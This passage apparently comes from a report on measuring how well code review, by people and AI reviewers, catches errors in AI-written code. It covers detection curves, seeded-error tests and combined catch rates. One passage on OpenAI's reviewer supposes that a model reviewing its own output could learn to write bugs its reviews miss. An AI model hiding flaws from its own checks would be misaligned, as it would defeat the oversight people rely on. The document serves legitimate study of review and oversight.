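| A few seconds on half, twenty minutes on the rest | 35% |
| A few seconds on nine in ten, about a hundred minutes on the tenth | 8% |

An organisation that puts its average time into the curve would report 51% in all four cases. It should apply the curve to each review's own time and then average the results. Reporting the median time instead doesn't help, because the median in the last row is a few seconds, which would suggest that reviewers catch nothing.

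If the average includes only reviews with a comment, it will also leave out the fastest approvals and make the problem worse.

Uneven reviewing can make sense when more time goes to the items with more errors. Suppose the half of the items that get eighteen minutes contain three quarters of the errors. The team then catches 0.75 × 67% + 0.25 × 15% ≈ 54% of errors, slightly more than if every item got ten minutes. The table assumes that errors are spread evenly, and a team that claims otherwise should have evidence of where its errors were.

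### What the clock records

Review software can usually report when someone opened a change and when they approved it, but the time between the two is a poor measure of how long they spent reading. If a reviewer opens a change, reads for five minutes, goes to lunch for an hour and then approves it, the log shows 65 minutes. The curve then gives a detection probability of 80% when it should give 31%.

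A common fix is to stop counting review time after a set period without scrolling, clicking or typing. A one-minute cut-off would leave out time a reviewer spends sitting still and thinking about a difficult function, while a ten-minute cut-off would count most short breaks as review. Calculating the detection probability with both cut-offs shows how much the choice matters.

Reading outside the review tool has the opposite effect. Some reviewers download a change, run it and read it in their own editor, then open the review page only to approve it. The log may record one minute, which the curve converts to a detection probability of 8%, when the reviewer spent half an hour and the probability should be 76%. Others read five related changes together, then approve them all within a few seconds. Before treating every two-second approval as worthless, an organisation should ask a sample of reviewers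 what they did before clicking, soon enough for them to remember.

Manual logs have problems too. Under the PSP, engineers must log all their time in whichever phase a program has reached, so time spent rewriting code during testing counts as testing. Vallespir and Nichols cite earlier work in which about 5% of the data from the course were wrong. Some NASA centres had entered meeting lengths multiplied by the number of people attending. Other entries listed meetings of more than 50 hours, probably because staff had added several sessions together. Shull and Seaman corrected the multiplied lengths and discarded any meeting length above four hours. In their earlier analysis, the recommended page rate had seemed to help in projects from 1995 onwards, but the effect disappeared after these corrections.

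### Why slow reviews can look worse

Even accurate records of review time would not show how time affects detection, because reviewers decide how long to spend and give easy changes less time. Suppose easy changes have a T of 2 minutes and get 4 minutes each, while hard ones have a T of 30 minutes and get 20. With P at 80% for both, reviewers catch 69% of the errors in the easy changes and 39% of those in the hard ones. Someone reading the log might conclude that spending longer makes reviewers worse, yet if they doubled their time on the hard changes, they would catch 59% of the errors in them.

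Differences in expertise distort the data in a similar way. A reviewer who knows the codebase may read twice as fast as a newcomer and still catch more errors, so comparing reviewers with each other makes speed look harmless or even helpful. Comparing each reviewer's quick reviews with their own slow ones removes that bias but doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between the reviews.

Finding an error can also lengthen a review. If a reviewer spots a bug after four minutes and spends sixteen more explaining it to the author, the log records a twenty-minute review that caught an error, which makes long reviews look more effective than they are. The log should therefore record when the reviewer first flagged the error as well as when they finished.

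Statistical adjustment can remove some of these distortions. Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for ability. In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) modeled what affects the number of defects a review finds and tested the model on more than 300 reviews of specifications, designs and code. But analysts can adjust only for recorded factors, and how hard a change looked to the reviewer usually isn't recorded.

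### Assigning review time at random

An organisation can avoid the problem by setting review times at random. It mixes seeded outputs with sound ones, and software assigns each output a time, say 2, 5, 15 or 40 minutes. The reviewer gives a verdict when the time is up. Hard outputs and expert reviewers are then as likely to get two minutes as forty, so any difference in hit rates larger than chance would produce comes from the review time.

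*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* randomised the number of reviewers on each team, the number of teams, and whether code authors had to repair defects between two inspections. It covered 88 inspections, with reviewers drawn from 11 experienced developers. It did not randomise reading time, but the same approach would work for that.

*Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search* (2005), which concerns US Army models of how observers find targets, reports that people detect a target faster on average when their search has a time limit. A value of T from a timed test may therefore be too short for ordinary work. When the limit is long, reviewers may stop early. If a reviewer allowed forty minutes stops reading after ten, the test measures the effect of allowing forty minutes, which may be what a manager wants to know, but it understates what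 forty minutes of reading would achieve.

A less artificial method is to vary the workload. Each week the organisers halve the queues of some randomly chosen reviewers, leave the others unchanged, and plant the same seeds in both groups' queues. Reviewers with shorter queues will probably spend longer on each item without being assigned a time. The effect will be small, though, so the organisers would need about 390 seeds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 45% to 55%. Assigning times as far apart as two and forty minutes should require far fewer.

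Timing reviewers on seeded outputs in the normal queue takes less effort and gives partial protection against confounding. The organisers know that each seeded output contains an error, and if several reviewers see the same one, they can compare quick and slow reviews of an identical change, so difficulty can't explain a difference in detection. But the reviewers still chose their own times, and one who hurried may also have been tired or less interested.

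### Fitting the curve

Suppose the organisers assign each of four times to 50 seeded outputs:

| Minutes assigned | Seeds caught out of 50 | Hit rate (95% Wilson interval) | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14% (7% to 26%) | 15% |
| 5 | 16 | 32% (21% to 46%) | 31% |
| 15 | 31 | 62% (48% to 74%) | 62% |
| 40 | 39 | 78% (65% to 87%) | 79% |

Fitting means choosing the P and T that make these results most probable. For each row, the analyst calculates p(t) and adds up

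caught × ln p(t) + missed × ln(1 − p(t)),

then searches for the pair with the highest total, which a spreadsheet's solver can do. The best pair here is about P = 80% and T = 10 minutes. The 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 67% to 93% for P and 5 to 15 minutes for T. The detection probability at ten minutes is a little more certain, at 41% to 60%, because a higher P tends to go with a longer T and the two partly cancel out.

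The long reviews are needed to estimate P. With only the first two rows, a curve with P = 100% and T = 13 minutes would fit just as well, and it would predict a hit rate of 95% at forty minutes. An organisation whose reviews are all short can estimate how quickly its reviewers start to find errors, but not how many they would find with more time.

When reviewers choose their own times, the estimate can use the exact time of each flag. A seed caught at time t contributes ln[(P/T)e^(−t/T)] to the log-likelihood, and a seed still missed when the reviewer stopped at time t contributes ln[1 − P(1 − e^(−t/T))]. This counts only the time before the flag, so the minutes spent writing it up no longer matter. It assumes that when reviewers stop is unrelated to how close they were to finding the error, which is doubtful because someone with a vague suspicion will probably read on.

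Reviewers need to check error-free outputs for the same range of times as outputs with errors, since they may raise more false alarms when they have longer to look. If the hit rate and the false alarm rate both rise with time, some of the apparent improvement comes from a lower criterion for flagging an output.

### One curve or several

The Coast Guard lists training, fatigue, distractions, and the object's size and contrast with its surroundings among the things that affect how well an observer searches. Reviewers and outputs differ in similar ways, so using one curve for all of them can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the outputs have a T of 5 minutes and half a T of 40, with P at 80% throughout. Reviewers who spend ten minutes on each output catch 69% of the errors in the first half and 18% in the second, or 43% overall. A single curve with the average T of 22.5 minutes predicts that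 they catch only 29%.

Estimating a separate curve for each combination of reviewer and output class takes a lot of reviewing time. The test above takes about 52 hours for the 200 seeds, and as long again for an equal number of sound outputs. Three classes of reviewer and four of output make twelve combinations, which would need 2,400 seeds and more than 600 hours, not counting the sound outputs. A team would do better to start with the one or two distinctions that seem to matter most, such as whether the reviewer has worked on that part of the code before. It can also assume that T is proportional to length, and pull the estimates for small classes towards the team's average, as it would for individual hit rates.

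Seniority may be a poor way to divide reviewers. Paulk found that years of experience did not predict the quality of the programs people wrote in the course, but their measured results on earlier programs did. Although this finding is about writing code rather than reviewing it, reviewers' past hit rates on seeded errors would probably be a better guide than job titles.

### Old curves and AI-written work

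The speed studies above all predate AI coding assistants. The PSP figures describe engineers checking small programs they had just written, so the engineers already knew what the code was for. Someone reviewing a change from an AI system has to work out its purpose, which lengthens the delay at the start and probably raises T. If nothing explains the purpose, P may fall too, as in Agarwal and colleagues' theory of review.

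The old errors were also different. About 40% of the coding defects in Vallespir and Nichols's data were syntax errors such as typing mistakes, and engineers reviewed their code before compiling it. Compilers now usually remove these errors before another person sees the change. The catch rate for the other errors may still have been at least 62%. The compiler found about 17 of every 100 coding defects after review. If those 17 were all syntax errors, and no other syntax errors reached the tests, engineers had caught 23 of the 40 syntax errors in review and 39 of the 60 other defects, which is about 65% of the others. But those were people's mistakes in short exercises, and an AI system may make mistakes that take longer to notice.

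AI tools can change how reviewers read code as well as the code itself. Suppose an AI-written summary leads reviewers to read only the parts it mentions. They find errors there faster, so T falls from 10 minutes to 5, but they never see the rest, so P falls from 80% to 50%. After five minutes, the detection probability is about 31% with or without the summary, so a test that gave reviewers five minutes would show no change. After twenty minutes, it is 69% without the summary and 49% with it.

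A team should therefore check its curve whenever it adopts a new AI system or review tool. A small check is to have reviewers spend ten minutes on each of 40 new seeds. If the curve in the example still holds, they should catch about 20. Given the uncertainty in both the curve and the new results, 12 or fewer, or 28 or more, would be good evidence that the curve no longer holds. This check would usually miss a smaller change, such as a fall from 51% to 40%, so even a curve that passes needs a margin for changes of that size.

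## Combining several reviewers, human and AI

A hit rate or a detection curve describes a single reviewer. Many AI outputs now get two reviews, often one from an AI system and one from a person. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review grew to cover most pull requests. When an output has two reviewers, its detection probability is the chance that at least one of them catches an error in it.

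If one reviewer catches errors with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, and the two are independent, that chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

An AI reviewer that catches 80% of errors and a person who catches 50% alone would then catch 90% between them, because the person finds half of the 20% that the AI misses. The general rule doesn't assume independence:

p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p(second catches it, given that the first missed it).

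If the person finds only 10% of what the AI missed, the two together catch 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 82% of errors. Out of 100 errors, 18 get through instead of 10. The person may still catch 50 of the 100 when working alone, but the AI also catches 48 of those.

Measuring each reviewer separately isn't enough to determine what share of errors they catch together. If the AI catches 80% of errors and a person catches 50%, their combined total could be anywhere from 80%, if the person finds nothing new, to 100%, if the person finds everything the AI missed. The chance that both miss an error is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) plus the covariance between their chances of catching each error. This covariance, which also distorts capture–recapture, is 0.08 in this example.

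Both rules assume that a flag from either reviewer stops the error. If authors dismiss a tenth of the AI's correct flags and nobody else catches those errors, the AI's flags stop 72% of errors instead of 80%, and the total drops to 74%. If the AI wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs and the person wrongly flags 5%, authors may also have to deal with false alarms on as many as 15% of sound outputs.

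### Bugs that are hard for everyone

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how much human and AI reviewers overlap in the real bugs they catch. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was merged, and the other half surfaced later. The researchers gave AI reviewers each original change without mentioning a bug, and counted the bug as caught if one of the reviewer's five top-ranked comments identified it.

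People caught 50% of the bugs. The best AI reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9%, including 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, people and the AI caught 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.642 = 82.1%, compared with the 86% expected if their chances of catching each bug were independent. People caught only 36% of the bugs that the AI missed.

The AI did not see the human reviewers' comments, so copying can't explain the overlap. More likely, some bugs are hard for both to catch. After adjusting for other factors, the odds that AI caught a bug were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the changed lines as if finding it required knowledge of other files or of how the program runs. Human reviewers probably also struggle with bugs that require this wider knowledge.

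The 50% comes from how the researchers built the benchmark and doesn't measure how often people catch bugs in general. A team can still use the 64.2% with its own human catch rate. If its people catch 30% of errors, the same AI reviewer would bring the total to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.642 ≈ 75%. That is probably too high, because the benchmark includes only bugs that someone eventually found, and detection fell by up to 25.5% when Yang and colleagues tried the method on two large private codebases.

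People and AI also tend to notice different things, which raises the total. In the same study, people were better at catching maintainability problems, while AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs and reliability bugs. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), which compared ChatGPT with human reviewers, found that ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that people had made on the same changes, and that about 40% of its additional suggestions were meaningful. Low overlap alone doesn't show that two reviewers work well together, because reviewers who each find very little will also overlap very little.

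### Models with the same blind spots

An AI reviewer may miss a mistake in AI-written code for the same reason that the author made it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more so for accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explained little of that trend. Both papers rely largely on test questions, where an error is a wrong answer, so they don't measure how often two models overlook the same bug.

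*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer, using 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewing model read it and returned either the same program or a corrected one, without running any code. The counts below come from the paper's pass rates and paired comparisons.

| Author | Reviewer | Faulty programs fixed | Working programs broken |
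|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two thirds of its own failures, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. Opus 4.7 repaired only three of its ten failures, but ten is too small a sample to support much of a conclusion, and GPT-5.5 repaired no more of them. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus 4.7's programs, it also broke more working ones than it fixed faulty ones. The rules for combining reviewers don't account for this damage, which can occur whenever a reviewer edits the work instead of commenting on it.

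Using a different model for the second review seems to help somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of code and text produced by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 64 of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85, or 57%. Opus alone found 37% and GPT-5.4 alone found 43%, so the mixed pair would have found 64% if the two models' misses had been independent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence is also weak because an automatic matcher decided which errors a review had found, and Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

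Adding more AI reviewers improves detection slightly and costs much more. Yang and colleagues had an agent merge three separate reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised the average detection rate from 57% to 61% at about 3.6 times the cost. An organisation that assumed the reviews were independent and multiplied their miss rates would have expected 92%. Using three different models gave 60%. Some of the shortfall may come from the merging, since a correct finding could drop out of the top five.

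### People who check after an AI

An AI reviewer makes errors rarer in the work that reaches a person. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and the AI catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 45 sound ones. Of the 875 outputs it passes, 20 are faulty, so error prevalence drops from 10% to 2.3%. For the reviewer with a d′ of 1.90 who treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that lowers the best hit rate from 91% to 71%. This calculation optimistically assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to detect than the ones the AI caught.

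People may also pay less attention. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. After three blocks without a mistake, the robot missed five defects in the last block. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, and those working alone found 4.2.

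Both groups took their time and inspected almost the entire surface of the boards, so a log of review time would not have revealed the difference. A detection curve fitted to people working alone may therefore overestimate how many errors people catch after an AI has checked the work, even with accurate timings. The robot caught about 95% of all the defects, and adding the students' 66% of the remainder brings the total to about 98%, still well above what the students working alone caught on those five. But about twice as many defects escaped as would have if the students had stayed as alert as those working alone.

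The effect is larger when radiologists get wrong AI advice. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays with and without advice that supposedly came from an AI. Four of the X-rays showed cancer, but the advice called them normal. The radiologists missed these cancers 2.7% of the time without the advice and 21% to 33% of the time with it, depending on how the researchers presented it. They missed fewer when the system drew a box around the suspicious area on the X-rays it called abnormal. The study had only four such cancers, and the session without advice always came first. But the radiologists also did better with the advice when it was right, so the study doesn't imply that they should work without it.

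Experience only partly protects reviewers from following an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. When the supposed AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

The closest experiment on code used an AI reviewer from the GPT-4 era. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in small programs and had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, review them. Some developers started from a ChatGPT review that contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers found a median of 50% with or without that help. If they had searched as well as they did unaided and also kept ChatGPT's correct findings,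 they would have found about 71%, assuming the two sets of findings were independent. They mostly commented on the lines that ChatGPT had picked out. They saved no time, and the additional issues they reported were mostly minor. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own.

A person working with an AI can catch more errors than the person would alone, but no more than the AI would alone. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that people wrote more comprehensive critiques of code with help from a model called CriticGPT, but these were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They did contain fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, so adding a person lowered the false alarm rate.

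People may not relax more after an AI than after a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one. Distrust of the AI may have kept them alert. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier experiments in which people didn't reduce their effort after a moderately reliable partner, and sometimes worked harder after a poor one. People could then become less careful as the AI reviewer before them improves.

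Of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed about the difficulties of using AI in review, 46% were concerned that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Respondents suggested useful ways to handle the other main difficulties, such as imprecise comments, but none for over-reliance.

### OpenAI's automated reviewer

OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every internal pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how the company trained it as part of its Codex coding models. The reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. With those abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

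*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* reports that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in the cloud. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. The 46% and 53% figures don't measure the share of errors the reviewer catches, because missed errors leave no comment and authors can misjudge the comments they get. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned that it was right only after an hour of investigation.

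OpenAI chose to miss somewhat more errors in return for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that developers bypass a noisy tool. The policy is to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 30. A comment about a bug that would waste ten hours is then worth making if it has more than a 7% chance of being right. For a flaw that would waste half an hour, the chance must exceed 75%. The AI reviewer comments only when its confidence exceeds the threshold, so the person who reviews next sees the same clean result whether the AI found nothing or withheld a suspicion.

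Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer with different computing budgets, which are comparable to a person's review time, on issues that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even a small budget recovered a substantial share of the issues, but the reviewer did consistently better on human-written code, and its results on Codex-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. Cutting the budget could therefore reduce detection most on AI-written work. The hit rates for both kinds of code are probably too high, as in any test built from errors already found.

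The same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, so it might learn to write bugs that its own reviews miss. Trębacz and colleagues don't measure this directly. They compare how often the reviewer finds actionable issues in code by Codex and by people, and consider it similarly effective on both so far. But the reviewer would produce fewer comments on Codex's code either if the model wrote fewer bugs or if it had become better at hiding certain bugs from itself.

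Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Trębacz said that people at OpenAI were already starting to rely on the reviewer's approval. The company tracks how often problems slip through, and she said this was not yet a prominent problem. She and her colleagues also report seeing fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, but they give no figures.

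### Testing the whole chain

The most direct way to measure the hit rate of a review chain is to plant errors in the outputs before the AI reviewer sees them and let them go through every stage, including the author's response to each flag. If the AI catches 80 of 100 planted errors and a person catches 2 of the other 20, the chain's hit rate is 82%, with a Wilson interval of 73% to 88%, and its end-to-end miss rate is 18%. These rates already reflect any dependence between the reviewers, so the estimate requires no assumptions about it.

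It gives little information about what the person adds, however. With 2 catches in 20, the person's hit rate on errors the AI missed could be from 3% to 30%. The organisers can measure this rate more precisely by running the AI reviewer on 500 seeds outside the queue and keeping the 100 or so it misses. At the average of $2.97 a review that Yang and colleagues paid for the best model, this would cost about $1,500. If people then catch 10 of the 100, the interval narrows to 6% to 17%.

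Reviewers should receive each of these seeds with the AI's original review, because the same AI might catch the error if it reviewed the output again. The organisers should spread the seeds among ordinary outputs. A queue full of errors that the AI has missed would teach reviewers to distrust it and search harder than they normally do.

Hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers for half of the seeded errors it missed would help show why people miss them too. Suppose people working alone catch 50% of all seeded errors and 30% of the ones the AI missed, but only 10% of the ones the AI missed when they can see that it found nothing. The drop from 50% to 30% happens because those errors are harder, and better specifications or a reviewer with different expertise might help. The drop from 30% to 10% comes from seeing the AI's verdict, so hiding it until the person has decided might help. Some real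 outputs also need to arrive without a verdict, or reviewers will learn that a missing verdict means a seeded error.

The organisers should record which AI system wrote each seed so that they can look for shared blind spots. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes planting known bugs and security flaws in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the author, a related model or an independent one. Seeds written by people, or made by a tool that alters single lines, can't show whether a reviewer overlooks its own model's typical mistakes.

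The organisers also need to repeat the test when the AI reviewer changes, which may be often. The best detection rate in Yang and colleagues' benchmark rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. Suppose a team's AI reviewer improves by that much, but its human reviewers trust it more and go from catching half of the errors it misses to catching only 5%. The chain's hit rate would then fall from 74% to 73%.

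## Calculating the weighted figure

Seeded tests, second reviews and detection curves all give detection probabilities. To turn them into one figure for a month's work, an organisation assigns each output i a detection probability dᵢ and a weight wᵢ, then calculates

detection-weighted coverage = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

dᵢ is the chance that the review of output i would have caught an error in it. It is zero if nobody reviewed the output, and if several reviewers did, it is the chance that at least one of them would have caught the error. An organisation that uses a detection curve should read dᵢ off the curve for each review's own time, since putting the average time into the curve gives too high a result.

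The weights determine what the figure measures. If every output has a weight of 1, the figure is the share of outputs effectively checked. A result of 15% means that review was equivalent to checking 150 of every 1,000 outputs perfectly and the rest not at all. If an output's weight is the number of serious errors the organisation expects it to contain, the figure is the share of serious errors that review should catch. An output with a one-in-five chance of a serious error has a weight of 0.2, and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance has a weight of 0.01.

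Health statisticians use a similar formula, which starts with crude coverage, the share of people needing a treatment who receive it. Ng, Fullman and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Coverage*, multiply this share by the quality of the treatment and weight each person by the health they stand to gain. Mexico's health ministry adopted the measure in 2001 to compare the country's states. *Advances in the measurement of coverage for RMNCH and nutrition*, a review of 36 articles on care for mothers and children, found average gaps of 10 to 38 percentage points between crude and quality-adjusted coverage, depending on the treatment.

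One part of the health formula doesn't suit review. Ng and colleagues measure health gains as a share of what a health system could deliver given its capacity. If an organisation's best reviewers could catch at most 80% of errors, the same adjustment would raise a weighted coverage of 40% to 50%, even though the errors that no reviewer can catch still go into use.

### A month of 1,000 changes

This example applies the proportions from the company that He and colleagues studied to 1,000 code changes at each end of the period. The hit rates, 50% for a review with a comment and 10% for a silent approval, are invented.

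| Kind of human review | Hit rate | Changes before | Hit rate × changes | Changes after | Hit rate × changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a comment | 50% | 390 | 195 | 210 | 105 |
| Silent approval | 10% | 500 | 50 | 470 | 47 |
| None | 0% | 110 | 0 | 320 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 245 | 1,000 | 152 |

Nominal coverage falls from 89% to 68%, a relative drop of about a quarter. With equal weights, detection-weighted coverage falls from 24.5% to 15.2%, a relative drop of 38%. Nearly all of that second drop comes from the 180 changes that no longer get a comment.

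Scaling both months to 1,000 changes leaves out the growth in volume. If one change in ten contains an error and the company now merges 3,100 changes for every 1,000 it used to merge, errors rise from 100 to 310. Reviewers catch about 47 of them, up from about 25, but there are 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each one catches only about a quarter more than before. The number of errors reviewers miss rises from about 75 to 263.

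The table also leaves out automated reviewers, which went from covering about 19% of the company's changes to about 84%. If their catches were unrelated to what people reviewed and found, they would need to catch only about 16% of the errors in the changes they review for people and software together to catch as large a share of errors as before.

### What a silent approval can catch

A reviewer who catches an error usually comments on it, so the review is no longer a silent approval. The 10% in the example is therefore the chance that someone who silently approved a change would have objected if it had contained an error.

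This affects how the organisers should sort the results of a seeded test. Suppose they plant 70 errors and reviewers catch 23, always with a comment. On another 20 seeds, reviewers comment on something else and miss the error, and they silently approve the remaining 27. Sorting the seeds by what the reviewers did gives a hit rate of 23 / 43 = 53% for commented reviews and zero for silent approvals. These rates give a weighted coverage of 0.21 × 53% ≈ 11% after the change. That is too low, because reviewers would have objected to some of the work they silently approved in the log if it had contained errors.

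The organisers should instead sort by something they know before the review starts, such as the type of change or how often the reviewer comments on similar ones. Suppose 40 of the 70 seeds are in changes that would normally draw a comment, and reviewers catch 20 of them, a hit rate of 50%. The other 30 are in changes that would normally get a silent approval, and reviewers catch 3, a hit rate of 10%. The organisers should sort the month's real changes by the same rule. Suppose, for simplicity, that this also gives 210 and 470.

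### Testing the weakest input

The hit rate for silent approvals is the weakest input, because nobody at the company measured it and it applies to more than two thirds of the reviewed changes. The simplest check is to recalculate the figure with a very low value and a fairly high one.

| Hit rate for silent approvals | Weighted coverage before | Weighted coverage after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
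| 10% | 24.5% | 15.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 24.6% |

The later month's figure more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, so a team that has only guessed this hit rate doesn't know its weighted coverage precisely. The fall between the two months is more certain, because it is 9 to 10 points in every row.

That comparison assumes that silent approvers were equally good at catching errors in both months. If they caught 10% of errors in the first month and 30% in the second, weighted coverage would have stayed at about 24.5%. But each reviewer had twice as many changes to review in the second month, so hit rates are more likely to have fallen. If they fell to 40% for commented reviews and 5% for silent approvals, weighted coverage in the second month would be 10.8%.

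The counts from the log can also be wrong. If an AI tool wrote the only comment on 30 of the 210 commented changes and posted it under an employee's name, those reviews should count as silent approvals, and weighted coverage becomes 14.0%.

### Adding the uncertainty from the tests

If reviewers catch 3 of 30 seeds, the measured hit rate is 10%, but the true rate could easily be 5% or 20%, so the weighted figure needs an interval too. The quickest method is a normal approximation, shown here for the later month, where the hit rates come from 20 catches in 40 seeds and 3 catches in 30.

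1. Calculate the standard error of each hit rate, √[h(1 − h)/n]. It is 7.9 percentage points for commented reviews and 5.5 for silent approvals.
2. Multiply each by the share of changes it applies to: 0.21 × 7.9 = 1.7 and 0.47 × 5.5 = 2.6.
3. Combine them: √(1.7² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.1.
4. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate: 15.2% ± 6.0, or about 9% to 21%.

Silent approvals account for less than a third of the estimate but about 70% of its variance, because there are so many of them. The team would need about four times as many seeds, for a total of 280, to halve the width of the interval.

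The approximation works poorly for rates near zero. For 3 of 30 alone, it gives a range of −1% to 21%, while the Wilson interval gives 3% to 26%.

Simulation avoids the problem. For each hit rate, the analyst draws a random value from a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate is given the test. A common choice, the Jeffreys posterior, has parameters hits + ½ and misses + ½, which here gives Beta(20.5, 20.5) and Beta(3.5, 27.5). The analyst puts the two values into the formula, records the result and repeats the whole process several thousand times. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(RAND(), 3.5, 27.5) produces one draw for silent approvals. The middle 95% of the results run from about 10.5% to 22.6%, slightly higher than the quick interval at both ends.

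*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses an AI model to find pregnancies recorded in police crash reports, carries uncertainty through 2,000 draws in much the same way. Its model raised no false positives in the validation sample, so resampling that sample would never have produced one, as if the true rate were known to be zero. The paper therefore draws the rate from the Jeffreys posterior. A team whose silent approvers caught none of 30 seeded errors has the same problem. The normal approximation would give their hit rate no uncertainty, while the Jeffreys posterior allows values up to about 8%. A hit rate of 8% would add nearly 4 points to the weighted figure.

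These intervals account only for chance variation in which seeded errors reviewers caught. If seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones, so that the true hit rates are three quarters of the measured ones, weighted coverage is 11.4%. Planting more seeds of the same kind would narrow the interval but not correct any such bias.

### Comparing two months

The normal approximation gives an interval of about 16% to 33% for the earlier month, which overlaps the 9% to 21% for the later one, so coverage may not have changed.

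But both figures use the same two hit rates. If the true rate for commented reviews is 40% instead of 50%, both months' figures are too high, and most of the mistake cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The fall is

(0.39 − 0.21) × 50% + (0.50 − 0.47) × 10% = 9.3 points,

with an interval of about 6.5 to 12.1. In a simulation, the analyst gets this result by using the same pair of draws for both months. *Counting the Uncounted* similarly runs a single chain of draws because the same validation sample enters every quantity it estimates.

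The narrower interval is correct only if reviewers were equally good in both months. If the team instead ran a separate test each month, with 40 and 30 seeds each time, and got the same hit rates, the interval for the fall would be about −1 to 19 points. A team that wants to know whether its reviewers have become worse has to run the second test, and it probably needs more than 70 seeds in each.

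### Weighting by serious errors

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 changes in the later month contain half of the serious errors. Each of those changes then has nine times the weight of any other. The number of reviews of each kind stays at 210, 470 and none for the remaining 320, but weighted coverage depends heavily on which changes got them:

| How people reviewed the 100 riskiest changes | Equal weights | Weighted by expected serious errors |
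|---|---|---|
| All with a comment | 15.2% | 30.7% |
| In the same proportions as the rest | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| All with a silent approval | 15.2% | 12.9% |
| Not at all | 15.2% | 8.4% |

In the first row, reviewers catch half of the serious errors in the 100 riskiest changes. The other 900 changes get 110 commented reviews and 470 silent approvals, which catch 102 / 900 = 11.3% of the errors in those changes. The risk-weighted figure is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 11.3% = 30.7%. When it is higher than the equal-weight figure, as it is here, reviewers are putting more effort into the riskier work.

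Real errors can be about this concentrated. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) ranked code changes at Meta by a model's estimate of how likely each was to cause a severe incident. The riskiest 10% accounted for 27.9% of such incidents, and the riskiest half for 84.6%. When a language model trained on past changes produced the ranking, the riskiest 10% accounted for 1.52 times as many, or about 42%. *DRS-OSS* (2025) tested a similar tool on open-source code, and the 30% of commits ranked riskiest contained 86.4% of the risky ones.

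The share of serious errors in the riskiest changes is uncertain. If the riskiest 100 changes all get commented reviews, weighted coverage is 22% when they contain 28% of the serious errors and about 35% when they contain 60%.

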